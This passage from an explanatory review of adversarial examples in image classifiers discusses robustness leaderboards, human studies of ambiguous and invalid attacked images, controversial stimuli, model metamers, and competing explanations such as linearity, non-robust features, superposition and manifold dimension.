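Bunzel gives 75.28% as the highest score under AutoAttack. That score belongs to MeanSparse, which adds an operation to this network after training. A stronger attack that accounts for the operation lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

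The highest AutoAttack score that Bunzel found on the ImageNet leaderboard is 62.12%, at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The model is a large vision transformer with MeanSparse, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 78.80%. The 62.12% score may be too high, since stronger attacks lowered the scores of both leading MeanSparse entries on CIFAR-10, by about 2 and 3 points. The leaderboard may also miss recent progress, because its newest models date from 2024.

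The 727 invalid pictures make up 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The three best entries on RobustBench, after correction for stronger attacks, are within 2.2 points of one another. Differences that small could depend on how many invalid pictures the attack happened to produce for each model, so they are weak evidence that one model classifies pictures more like people do than another.

### Checking pictures with people first

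Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their attacked pictures into a public online quiz so that others could add to their estimate. A larger study would also need a sound method for recruiting people and analysing their answers. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) developed one in *SCOOTER* for a related purpose, to test whether people notice the changes made by unrestricted attacks. These attacks have no norm budget and may, for example, recolour a whole wall.

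The study's 346 participants gave over 34,000 ratings, covering about 3,000 real ImageNet photographs and 7,000 adversarial versions. The adversarial versions all fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and came from six attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models. Before starting, participants had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they understood the task. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with six hidden checks for inattention.

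A study may find no significant difference between real and altered pictures simply because it had too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore required positive evidence that the average ratings differed by less than 0.2. No attack came close to meeting this standard, and even for the least noticeable one, the real pictures averaged 0.59 and the altered ones −0.52.

An attack's success rate did not reliably indicate how natural its pictures looked. The attack with the most noticeable changes fooled the network on 92% of the photographs, and the one with the least noticeable changes fooled it on 8%.

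Automatic substitutes for human raters did badly. A combined score from seven standard measures of image quality ranked the attack with the most noticeable changes as the best of the six. GPT-4o recognised about 90% of the altered pictures from four of the attacks but only 29% of those from the least noticeable one. Using a model instead of human raters is also risky for validity checks. In the CIFAR-10 study, GPT-4 gave the original class for 44% of the attacked pictures, while people did so for 64%.

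SCOOTER asked people whether a picture looked modified, not what it showed, so it doesn't repeat the CIFAR-10 study. A lizard with an unnatural red tint looks modified but is still plainly a lizard, while a deceptive picture might look like an ordinary photograph of the wrong animal. To find invalid adversarial images, researchers would have to keep SCOOTER's recruitment and screening but ask people to name the object and say how sure they are.

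Such a check would be affordable. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing one attack at about £215, for 50 participants and 5,000 ratings. If naming an object takes about as long as judging whether a picture looks real, ten answers for each of the 2,629 failures would cost about £1,100. Ten answers for each of the 10,000 attacked pictures would cost about £4,300, and would also show where the network still gave the original label but people no longer did. Researchers would need to repeat the check for every model they compare, because the attack produces different pictures for each one.

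## Do models and people find the same images ambiguous?

Ordinary image classifiers are only slightly more uncertain about images that divide people than about other images. Training them on the spread of people's answers can make their uncertainty match human disagreement much more closely. Researchers can also make images that two robust models confidently label differently from each other, even though most people agree on the label.

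### How to measure ambiguity

The usual method is to ask many people to label an image and measure how widely their answers spread. Most studies use entropy:

H = −(1/log K) × the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ over all labels

K is the number of available labels and pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i. Dividing by log K puts the result between 0 and 1. The table gives examples for handwritten digits, where K is 10.

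| People's answers | Entropy |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone chooses 4 | 0 |
| 90% choose 4 and 10% choose 9 | 0.14 |
| Half choose 4 and half choose 9 | 0.30 |
| Equal shares choose each of the ten digits | 1 |

A digit exactly halfway between a 4 and a 9 has an entropy score of only 0.30, while unreadable noise could score close to 1. The ambiguity standard requires images that divide people between two classes, so choosing the images with the highest entropy doesn't identify the right ones.

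Entropy also depends on which answers people are allowed to give. Suppose ten people must label each of three images as a 4 or a 9. The first is a digit halfway between the two, the second is noise, and the third shows a clear 4 next to a clear 9. Each image could split people five to five, although only the first is ambiguous in the intended sense.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided this problem by asking people to rate how likely each digit was to be present, from 0% to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%. A person could give 50% to both 4 and 9 for the first image, 0% to every digit for the second, and 100% to both digits for the third.

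A simpler improvement is to keep the forced choice and also ask people how confident they are. Reznik and colleagues had people mark each choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". These labels can distinguish an image that leaves everyone unsure from one that divides people into two confident groups, but people still can't answer "neither".

### The human noise ceiling

Because people disagree, no model can predict every person's answer. The human noise ceiling estimates the best score a model could reach. Reznik and colleagues showed each image to ten people and calculated two bounds on this ceiling. For the lower bound, they predicted each person's answer from the majority answer of the other nine. For the upper bound, they used the majority answer of all ten, including the person whose answer they were predicting.

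If eight people see a dog and two see a frog, both methods predict "dog" for everyone and are right 80% of the time. A model that gives one answer per image can't do better. The bounds differ only when people split five to five. Leaving out any one person then gives the other side a majority, so the lower bound is 0%. The upper bound counts the tie as 50%, which is also the best any model could do.

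### CIFAR-10H

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, an early large collection of human answer distributions. It contains 511,400 answers from 2,571 people, who labelled the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with about 51 answers per image. People chose from the ten class names, with no time limit and no "none of these" option. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs, so measuring disagreement about them would take far more answers.

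In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared these answers with the outputs of eight ordinary networks. All eight networks agreed on the label for 83.5% of the images, while people were unanimous on 35.7%. On 50.4% of the images, the networks were unanimous but the people were not.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because 51 people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight networks. If each person clicked the wrong button on 2% of trials, all 51 would agree on only about 36% of perfectly clear images, while eight people would agree on 85%. Both figures are close to what Singh and Pakrashi found, so counting unanimous images reveals little about real ambiguity in CIFAR-10H.

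But slips can't explain all the disagreement. People's second most common answers tended to be related animals, such as horse for a deer or dog for a cat. Peterson and colleagues varied the button positions, so random slips would not have produced this pattern.

Singh and Pakrashi's second dataset, FER+, is a fairer test. In it, up to ten people chose one of eight expressions for each photograph of a face. People were unanimous on 28.0% of the test images, and the networks were unanimous on 56.3%. If ten people each mislabelled 2% of clear images by accident, they would still be unanimous on 82% of them, so most of the disagreement about faces must be real.

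A better comparison uses the whole range of uncertainty. Rank correlation is 1 if ordering the images by a model's uncertainty gives the same order as people's disagreement, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For single networks, it was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi note that the FER+ networks trained on majority votes from several people, while the CIFAR-10 networks trained on single labels. The correlation is probably also higher on FER+ because people disagree much more about faces, so the order of the images depends less on a few stray answers.

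People tend to disagree less about images that models classify with high confidence. On the 84.0% of CIFAR-10H images where the networks' average confidence was above 95%, people's answers had an average entropy of 0.057. The average over all images was 0.075, which implies an average of about 0.17 on the remaining 16%, three times as high. But people sometimes disagree about images that every network labels confidently.

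### Training on people's answers

Classifiers normally train on one label per image. An image that 60% of people call a cat and 40% call a dog is labeled "cat", so training doesn't reward the model for giving "dog" any probability. Peterson and colleagues instead trained networks to reproduce the full distribution of human answers. One VGG network's mismatch with people's answers, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.54 after further training on ordinary labels and 0.34 after training on the human distributions.

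Peterson and colleagues also reported that this training made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. They reported this a year before researchers had AutoAttack as a shared test, so the finding needs checking with stronger attacks.

*Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) measured the effect on uncertainty directly. It used CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N, which has new human labels for CIFAR images, and ImageNet-16H, which has noisy photographs in 16 classes. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the entropy of the model's output and the entropy of people's answers.

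| Images | People per image | Trained on single labels | Trained on human distributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H | about 50 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | 4 to 6 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H | 4 to 6 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Five other methods of estimating uncertainty, including averaging several networks, hardly raised the correlations for single-label training. The best results were 0.24, 0.01 and 0.35. Training on human answers helped more, but the correlations remained modest. These correlations might understate the true agreement where only four to six people labelled each image, because chance then strongly affects which images appear to divide people.

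### A series from duck to rabbit

Few natural photographs are truly ambiguous, so some researchers make ambiguous images. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* found that classifiers switch labels more abruptly than people and at different points. The researchers made 300 images by blending a text-to-image generator's internal codes for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit. They asked people to label each image "duck" or "rabbit" and compared the answers with the outputs of eight ImageNet classifiers.

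The classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" at blends containing more duck than the blend that split people evenly. People switched closer to an even blend, but this doesn't make their answers more correct, because a 50% setting in the generator needn't produce an image that looks half like each animal. The difference in switching points matters for the ambiguity standard because some images on a classifier's boundary looked more like a duck to most people, and the classifiers favoured "rabbit" for some images that split people evenly.

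### Digits from the boundaries of classifiers

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, started from the models instead. They made digits on which classifiers were undecided or disagreed, then asked people what they saw. The images came from a diffusion model that had learned to draw MNIST digits. At each step of removing noise, the program also nudged the image towards one of two goals:

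- One classifier gives nearly equal probabilities to two chosen digits, such as 3 and 5.
- One classifier is confident that the image is a 3, and another is confident that it is a 5.

The researchers used five classifiers, from logistic regression to a vision transformer. To avoid unreadable images, they asked people whether generated images were digits at all and trained a network to predict their answers. They used the network's predictions to guide the generator, and kept only images that the network scored above 0.5.

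They then asked people to choose a digit from 0 to 9 for each remaining image. After excluding 154 people who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. This dataset is called variMNIST.

People disagreed to some degree about more than half the images, which rarely happens with unaltered MNIST digits. Accidental wrong answers can't explain the difference, because variMNIST has only about six answers per image. People also took longer over the images they disagreed about more, with a rank correlation of 0.55, which suggests that many of them were hesitating.

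Some pairs of digits worked much better than others. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of answers were one of the two intended digits and each digit got at least 10%. More than 35% of images succeeded for the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but fewer than 3% did for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, or 7 and 8. With six answers, a five-to-one split counts as a success, so the answers for successful images weren't always close to evenly divided.

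These results show that parts of ordinary classifiers' boundaries pass through images that people find ambiguous, but not that the classifiers' minimal adversarial examples are ambiguous. The diffusion model favours images that look like handwriting, and the filter removes most of those that don't. When the researchers left out what the diffusion model had learned about digits, the images were very noisy. An attacker looking for the smallest change has no reason to avoid such noise.

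In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to make faces with uncertain expressions. They collected 22,450 answers from 66 people on 1,678 images, and people disagreed about the great majority of the images. This is weaker evidence than the result for digits, because people often disagree about ordinary photographs of faces too.

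### Predicting which digits divide people

The fact that an image was on a classifier's boundary didn't show how ambiguous people found it. Before Wei and colleagues trained their VGG network on human answers, its uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with people's. After they trained it on a mixture of MNIST and variMNIST, the correlation was 0.74 on images held back from training.

How the researchers selected the images may partly explain the low starting value. They kept images on which a classifier was almost evenly split between two digits, or on which two classifiers were each more than 90% confident of different digits. The targeted classifiers' uncertainty could therefore vary only a little with people's uncertainty.

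The later value shows that a fairly small network can learn which digits people find ambiguous, at least among images made in the same way. The extra training didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits. But the researchers didn't attack the retrained networks, so it is unclear whether those networks' minimal adversarial examples also became more ambiguous.

### Digits made to divide two particular people

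Wei and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the network for each person. On average, these copies predicted their person's choices about 5% more accurately than the network trained on everyone's answers, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people. The gain was largest on the images that divided people most, which suggests that people disagree partly because of consistent personal habits.

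To test this, the researchers invited 18 new people to a laboratory in six groups of three. Each person labelled about 500 digits from variMNIST, and the researchers trained a separate network on each person's answers. For each of the 18 pairs within the groups, they generated about 180 images that the two people's networks classified as different digits. Both people then labelled these images.

The share of images on which the two people chose different digits, both from the intended pair, was about 3 percentage points higher than for the variMNIST images. When the two people split this way, the share of cases in which each chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12%. So the personal networks had learned something about how individuals differ, but they could influence only a small fraction of answers.

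### Controversial stimuli

A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently label differently. Golan and colleagues introduced controversial stimuli as a way to compare models without knowing the correct label in advance. If one model labels an image as a 7 and another labels it as a 3, at least one must be wrong. The method also covers adversarial examples, which are images that a model labels differently from people.

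For models A and B, and the digits 7 and 3, the score of an image is the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

If A gives 90% to 7 and 5% to 3, while B gives 85% to 3 and 10% to 7, the four numbers are 0.90, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, so the score is 0.85. The program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

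In a comparison of nine MNIST models, 30 people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. People usually saw no digit in images designed to get different labels from two ordinary networks. Images designed to get different labels from an ordinary network and ABS, the generative model described earlier, were almost always recognisable digits that matched the label from ABS.

Of the nine models, ABS predicted people's ratings best, though still clearly below the noise ceiling. On the ordinary digits alone, it did worse than the standard networks. Its advantage therefore came from unusual images, where a model has to generalize beyond its training data.

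Golan and colleagues also tested seven CIFAR-10 models with 60 people. A joint energy-based model did best overall, but on the controversial images alone it was not significantly better than two adversarially trained networks. Every model was again below the noise ceiling.

### Robust models on unusual photographs

Reznik and colleagues extended the method to four robust ImageNet models, two convolutional networks and two transformers. They searched through the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates photographs, because changing pixels directly to make robust models disagree had often produced images that people couldn't recognise. Each image depended on 130 numbers, 128 for random variation and two that mixed a pair of ImageNet classes, such as lion and race car. An evolutionary search adjusted these numbers until one model gave high probability to the first class and another model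 to the second.

The researchers made 1,008 images, 168 for each of the six pairs of models. Sixty people judged the images by choosing between the two target classes, and each image received ten answers. The table shows how often different predictions matched an individual person's choice.

| Prediction | Match with people's choices |
| --- | --- |
| Four main models, on images targeting them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
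| Majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Four main models, on images targeting other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| Another individual person, on all images | 81.3% on average |

People split evenly on only about 4% of the 1,008 images. This estimate comes from the noise ceiling, whose lower and upper bounds averaged 85.9% and 88.1% across all the images. The bounds differ only on images where people split five to five, and on each of those they differ by 50 percentage points.

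The models also did no better on the images people found clearest. When all ten people gave an image the same label, each model matched that label 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the models matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, compared with a ceiling of about 93%.

### Did the design force the result?

The two targeted models always favour opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches any person's choice. The average over all four models therefore had to be about 50%.

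But no single model had to score 50%. If one model had shared people's boundaries, it would have matched their answers on almost every image where they agreed with each other, whichever model it was paired with. Reznik and colleagues checked this by replacing the human answers with simulated ones, drawn from one model's predictions with enough randomness added to reproduce how much real people disagreed. That model then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, depending on which model they used. No model stood out like this in the real experiment.

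Two models can't both score highly on images made to have them disagree. But the search found all the clear images of this kind that the researchers had planned, which would have been difficult if both models had shared people's boundaries.

The near-chance scores still exaggerate how often these models disagree with people in general, because the researchers searched for each model's mistakes but not for those of individual people. The 17 other models give a fairer comparison because the researchers didn't use them to make or choose the images. Their average agreement with people was 14 points lower than the agreement between one person and another. Even this gap may be larger than it would be on other images, since robust models with similar training may share some of the mistakes the researchers searched for.

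Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, accuracy on ordinary images, or model size. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Why these are not minimal adversarial examples

Adversarial training taught the robust models to handle changes of up to 4/255 to ordinary photographs, but BigGAN's images can differ from such photographs by far more. These disagreements therefore don't mean that the models failed at that task.

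Another difference is that each targeted model is confident about a controversial stimulus, whereas a model is nearly tied between two classes on a minimal adversarial example. Controversial stimuli therefore test whether people agree with the model, not whether they also hesitate.

The results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, who changed what people see by using perturbations from a robust model. A model can share enough features with people to guide such changes even if it places the boundaries between classes differently.

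### What models treat as the same

A model can also be wrong by ignoring differences that people see. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied this with model metamers, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activity inside a model. They made them as follows:

1. Give the model a photograph and record the activity at one stage of its processing.
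2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Adjust the pixels until the new image produces nearly the same activity at that stage.
4. Check that the model gives both images the same label.

Later stages receive only what earlier stages pass on, so the model can't recover a difference that an earlier stage has removed. If people are insensitive to the same differences as the model, they should be able to recognise the object in the new image.

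The earlier two-number example shows how a model can be too sensitive and too invariant at once. People answer "yes" when z₁ is positive, and the over-sensitive model outputs "yes" when z₁ + 3z₂ is positive. The model gives the inputs (2, 0) and (−1, 1) the same score of 2, so they are metamers for the model, but people answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

Feather and colleagues tested ten ordinary image networks. People saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers generated from the networks' early stages, but were close to chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still labelled these images as they had labelled the original photographs.

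Adversarial training made the late-stage metamers easier to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not. People still recognised the robust networks' metamers less reliably than ordinary photographs. The forced choice also inflated their scores, because people can sometimes pick the right category from a few hints left in a badly distorted image.

As with controversial stimuli, more robust models didn't reliably agree more closely with people. Across 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, not statistically significant. In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image network, were about equally robust, but people recognised one version's metamers much more easily.

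Other models tended to fail on the same metamers as people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch is specific to each model and not required for image recognition. Reznik and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since each of their four models agreed with people much more often on images made to target other models.

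## Why do such small changes fool machines?

Researchers disagree about why tiny changes fool image networks. Some attribute it to the way a network adds up its inputs, some to the patterns it learns from its training data, and others to the enormous variety of images it assigns to a single class. A good explanation has to account for both how small the changes in minimal adversarial examples are and what they look like, since a small change can still be meaningful to people.

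### Tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results. Suppose an attacker may change every value by at most ε. To raise the score, the attacker raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total effect is

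ε × m × n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

If the attacker shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the score changes by 0.031 × 3,072 × m, or about 96m. That is as much as switching 96 values from one end of their range to the other. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If the weights are all about equally large, it typically changes the score by only 1.7m, about 1/55 as much as the attacker's shift.

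This also explains why training with random noise doesn't protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on noisy digits, and both still misclassified between 86% and 91% of single-step adversarial examples, about as many as an ordinary network.

If the weights and the correct class's lead stay the same, doubling the number of values halves the change each value needs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) measured the perturbations that fooled networks at several image resolutions. On one image set, the typical change per value at 400 pixels across was about a quarter of that at 64 pixels across. The formula would predict 1/39, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. It correctly predicts a decrease but greatly overestimates its size.

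How a perturbation looks depends on which weights the model has learned, so linearity alone doesn't explain why the changes look meaningless. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation followed the signs of the weights, and people couldn't readily see what it had to do with 3s and 7s. But the matched model in the earlier two-number example is also linear, and its minimal adversarial example splits people almost evenly.

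Salvatore and colleagues add that linearity does not easily explain why multi-step attacks work so much better than single-step attacks. On a truly linear model, a single step would be the best possible attack.

### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

The weights might look meaningless because the training data contain useful patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

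the average of y × f(x) is above zero

and robust if

the average of [ the minimum of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] is above zero

Suppose a feature's average is 0.5, and an attacker can always push it 0.8 in the wrong direction. Its average under attack is then −0.3, so it points to the wrong class. Such a feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using it anyway, because training only measures how well the network predicts labels.

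To test whether networks really learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the picture as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

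| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on an ImageNet subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the hardest test. If every dog is labeled "cat", the visible shape of a dog predicts "cat" throughout the training set, and a network that learned only shapes would get real dogs wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something in the perturbations that real cats also have.

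On this account, the perturbation in a minimal adversarial example is small because some useful patterns are faint, and it looks meaningless because people don't use those patterns. The same perturbation should also fool other networks trained on similar data, since they learn similar patterns. "Meaningless" may be too strong, though, because Menn and colleagues found recognisable features when they averaged perturbations.

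Two replies limit what the experiment shows. Gabriel Goh calculated that a small part of the accuracy with random targets could come from visible features that leak into the perturbations. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained the same way, and new networks trained on these examples learned very little.

### Are the smallest perturbations different?

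Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). With random targets, training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy, while training on examples that fooled only one network gave 11.3%, barely better than guessing. They call the second kind "adversarial bugs" because these examples exploit a quirk of one network instead of a pattern in the data.

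To measure how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design from different random starting points. If a perturbation fools the attacked network but hardly changes the combined output of the other four, it is probably a bug. They measured this change for attacks on an ordinary network. In 39.6% of successful attacks at a budget of 3/255, it was less than a tenth of the typical difference in output between real pictures of the two classes. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%.

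The smallest perturbations are therefore more likely to exploit quirks, and the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe may not explain many minimal adversarial examples. These quirks should look arbitrary even to another network, and they are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures whose perturbations were designed not to transfer to other networks. The attacked network returned to the correct label 86% of the time, whereas with ordinary attacks it kept the wrong label 95% of the time.

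The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its parameters don't raise its loss much. It cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average L2 change needed to alter the predictive patterns stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

### Features that interfere with one another

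Another explanation is superposition. A network layer with 512 numbers can represent thousands of features if each feature is a direction in the layer's space and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap normally causes little trouble because few features are active in any one picture, but an attacker can activate many at once.

If the "cat" direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 50 other features, raising each of those features by 0.1 raises the "cat" reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, though each one contributes only 0.01. This is the same adding-up argument, applied to features instead of pixels. It predicts small perturbations that look like noise, because the features involved have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

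Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing, which is called superposition. For ResNet-18, an ordinary-sized image network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and only indirectly. A tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features worked better on robust versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

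They also suggest another interpretation of the relabelling experiment. If perturbations activate combinations of features that the network uses, a new network could learn from the perturbations even without special faint patterns in the data.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features in small linear networks to predict the best perturbation for individual attacks. The perturbations that an attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations scored 0. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features became more similarly arranged. Attacks on vision transformers also had the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition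 is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

### A set of images that fills the space

Salvatore and colleagues asked how many different images a network would accept as a cat. They defined the network's perceptual manifold for cats as the set of all possible images to which it gives "cat" a probability above 90%. To explore these manifolds, they collected up to a million images per class by the method described earlier, adjusting random static until the network's probability for the class passed 90%.

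They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the pictures vary, using two measures. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the pictures along one of their main directions of variation. If the pictures vary equally in two directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates.

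The nearest-neighbour measure compares the distances from each picture to its closest and second-closest neighbours in the sample. In a space with many dimensions, these distances are nearly equal. The second distance is more than 10% longer than the first for about 39% of points in 10 dimensions, but for fewer than 0.01% of points in 100 dimensions. This method needs enormous samples when the dimension is high, so its figures for networks are lower bounds.

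The two measures can differ. A circle drawn on paper has a participation ratio of 2 because it extends equally in two directions, but its nearest-neighbour dimension is 1 because a point on the circle can only move along it.

| Network | Measure | Images the network accepts | Photographs of one class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | Participation ratio | about 3,060 of 3,072 | about 10 |
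| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | Nearest neighbours | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | Participation ratio | over 130,000 of 150,528 | about 20 |

CLIP gave similar results. The pictures it matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" varied in over 135,000 dimensions, and so did those it matched with a string of gibberish.

### Why would such a set be close to every image?

A wire stretched across a room leaves most points in the room far away. A sheet comes closer to more of them, and a large block can fill most of the room. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise by imagining the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a picture space with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

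(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The squared gap between the picture and the ellipsoid's centre averages 1/6 in each direction. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so the whole gap remains there. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid reaches a distance R from its centre, so only the part of the gap beyond R remains. With half-axes chosen between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3.

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid | Squared distance from the formula |
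| --- | --- |
| 20 | 509 |
| 1,500 | 262 |
| 3,072 | 11 |

Two random pictures have an average squared distance of 512, so a set with 20 dimensions is hardly closer than a single picture. For the full-dimensional case, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50, while the formula gives 11. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, so it underestimates the distance when the axes are unequal.

If every class has a set like this, each picture should have a small perturbation towards every class. The perturbation should also look like noise, because if the set for cats extends in nearly all directions, a perturbation can reach it without drawing anything like a cat. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* supports the first prediction. For pictures 64 pixels across, perturbations towards a chosen class were only about twice as long as perturbations that could end in any wrong class, and for pictures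 400 pixels across they were 1.5 times as long. Paiton and colleagues likewise found that the boundary stays close to a picture in many directions at once.

But the ellipsoid doesn't explain how small the perturbations are. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared length of about 3, well below even the full-dimensional distance of 50. Real sets must come closer to pictures than the smooth ellipsoid does, so their detailed shape must matter as well as their dimension.

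### The test on 18 networks

If the argument is right, more robust networks should accept a lower-dimensional set of pictures for each class, and these sets should be farther from other pictures. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from random static to the set was close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for those with the lowest. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

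Even 250 dimensions is about 25 times the number for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues displayed pictures sampled from four of the networks and saw recognisable objects only in the classes with the fewest dimensions.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Recognisable pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| 43% | 1,397 to 3,016 | none |
| 60% | 307 for dogs, 289 for horses | dogs and horses |
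| 71% | 140 for horses, 133 for dogs, 80 for deer | horses, dogs and deer |

The researchers judged these pictures by eye. A picture can be recognisable as a horse even if the network doesn't separate horses from dogs where people do, and Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks often don't.

### Does high dimension cause the problem?

One weakness is the comparison with photographs, since people also recognise drawn cats and cats behind a layer of static. Static changes a picture in all 3,072 directions, so the full set of pictures that people accept as cats must, strictly speaking, have 3,072 dimensions too.

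That doesn't put people's cats close to everything else, because a set can extend in every dimension and still be small. By the formula, a ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions has an average squared distance of about 468 from a random picture, nearly as large as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid's. The distance depends on how far a set extends in each direction. The participation ratio partly captures this, since it gives little weight to directions with little variance, but a simple count of dimensions doesn't.

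The sampling also differed, because the network's pictures began as static and the human set consisted of photographs. A fairer comparison would start from static for people too and measure how much has to change before they see a cat. Gaziv and colleagues did something close to this. They altered static by an L2 distance of 30, and people chose the intended animal 70% of the time. Two random static pictures with the same dimensions are about 158 apart, so some static may be fairly close to what people accept too. But those people had to choose one of nine animals, which is a much weaker test than requiring 90% confidence.

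Starting from static also affects the main result, the measured dimension. A million pictures of untouched static would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for the ordinary network. The network classified the static as a cat after so little change that the pictures were still essentially static. This is a serious fault in the network, since people would see no cat in any of them. But the dimension and the distance are not independent evidence, because small changes leave the samples close to where they started, which makes the measured distance short and the measured dimension high.

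Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements starting from real photographs to check that static was a fair starting point. The distances were slightly shorter, but networks with longer distances from static also tended to have longer distances from photographs.

The 90% threshold may exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, while an ordinary network's confidence is often above 95%. Many photographs of real cats therefore fall outside a robust network's "cat" set. Some of the fall in dimension may reflect this lower confidence rather than a better representation of what cats look like.

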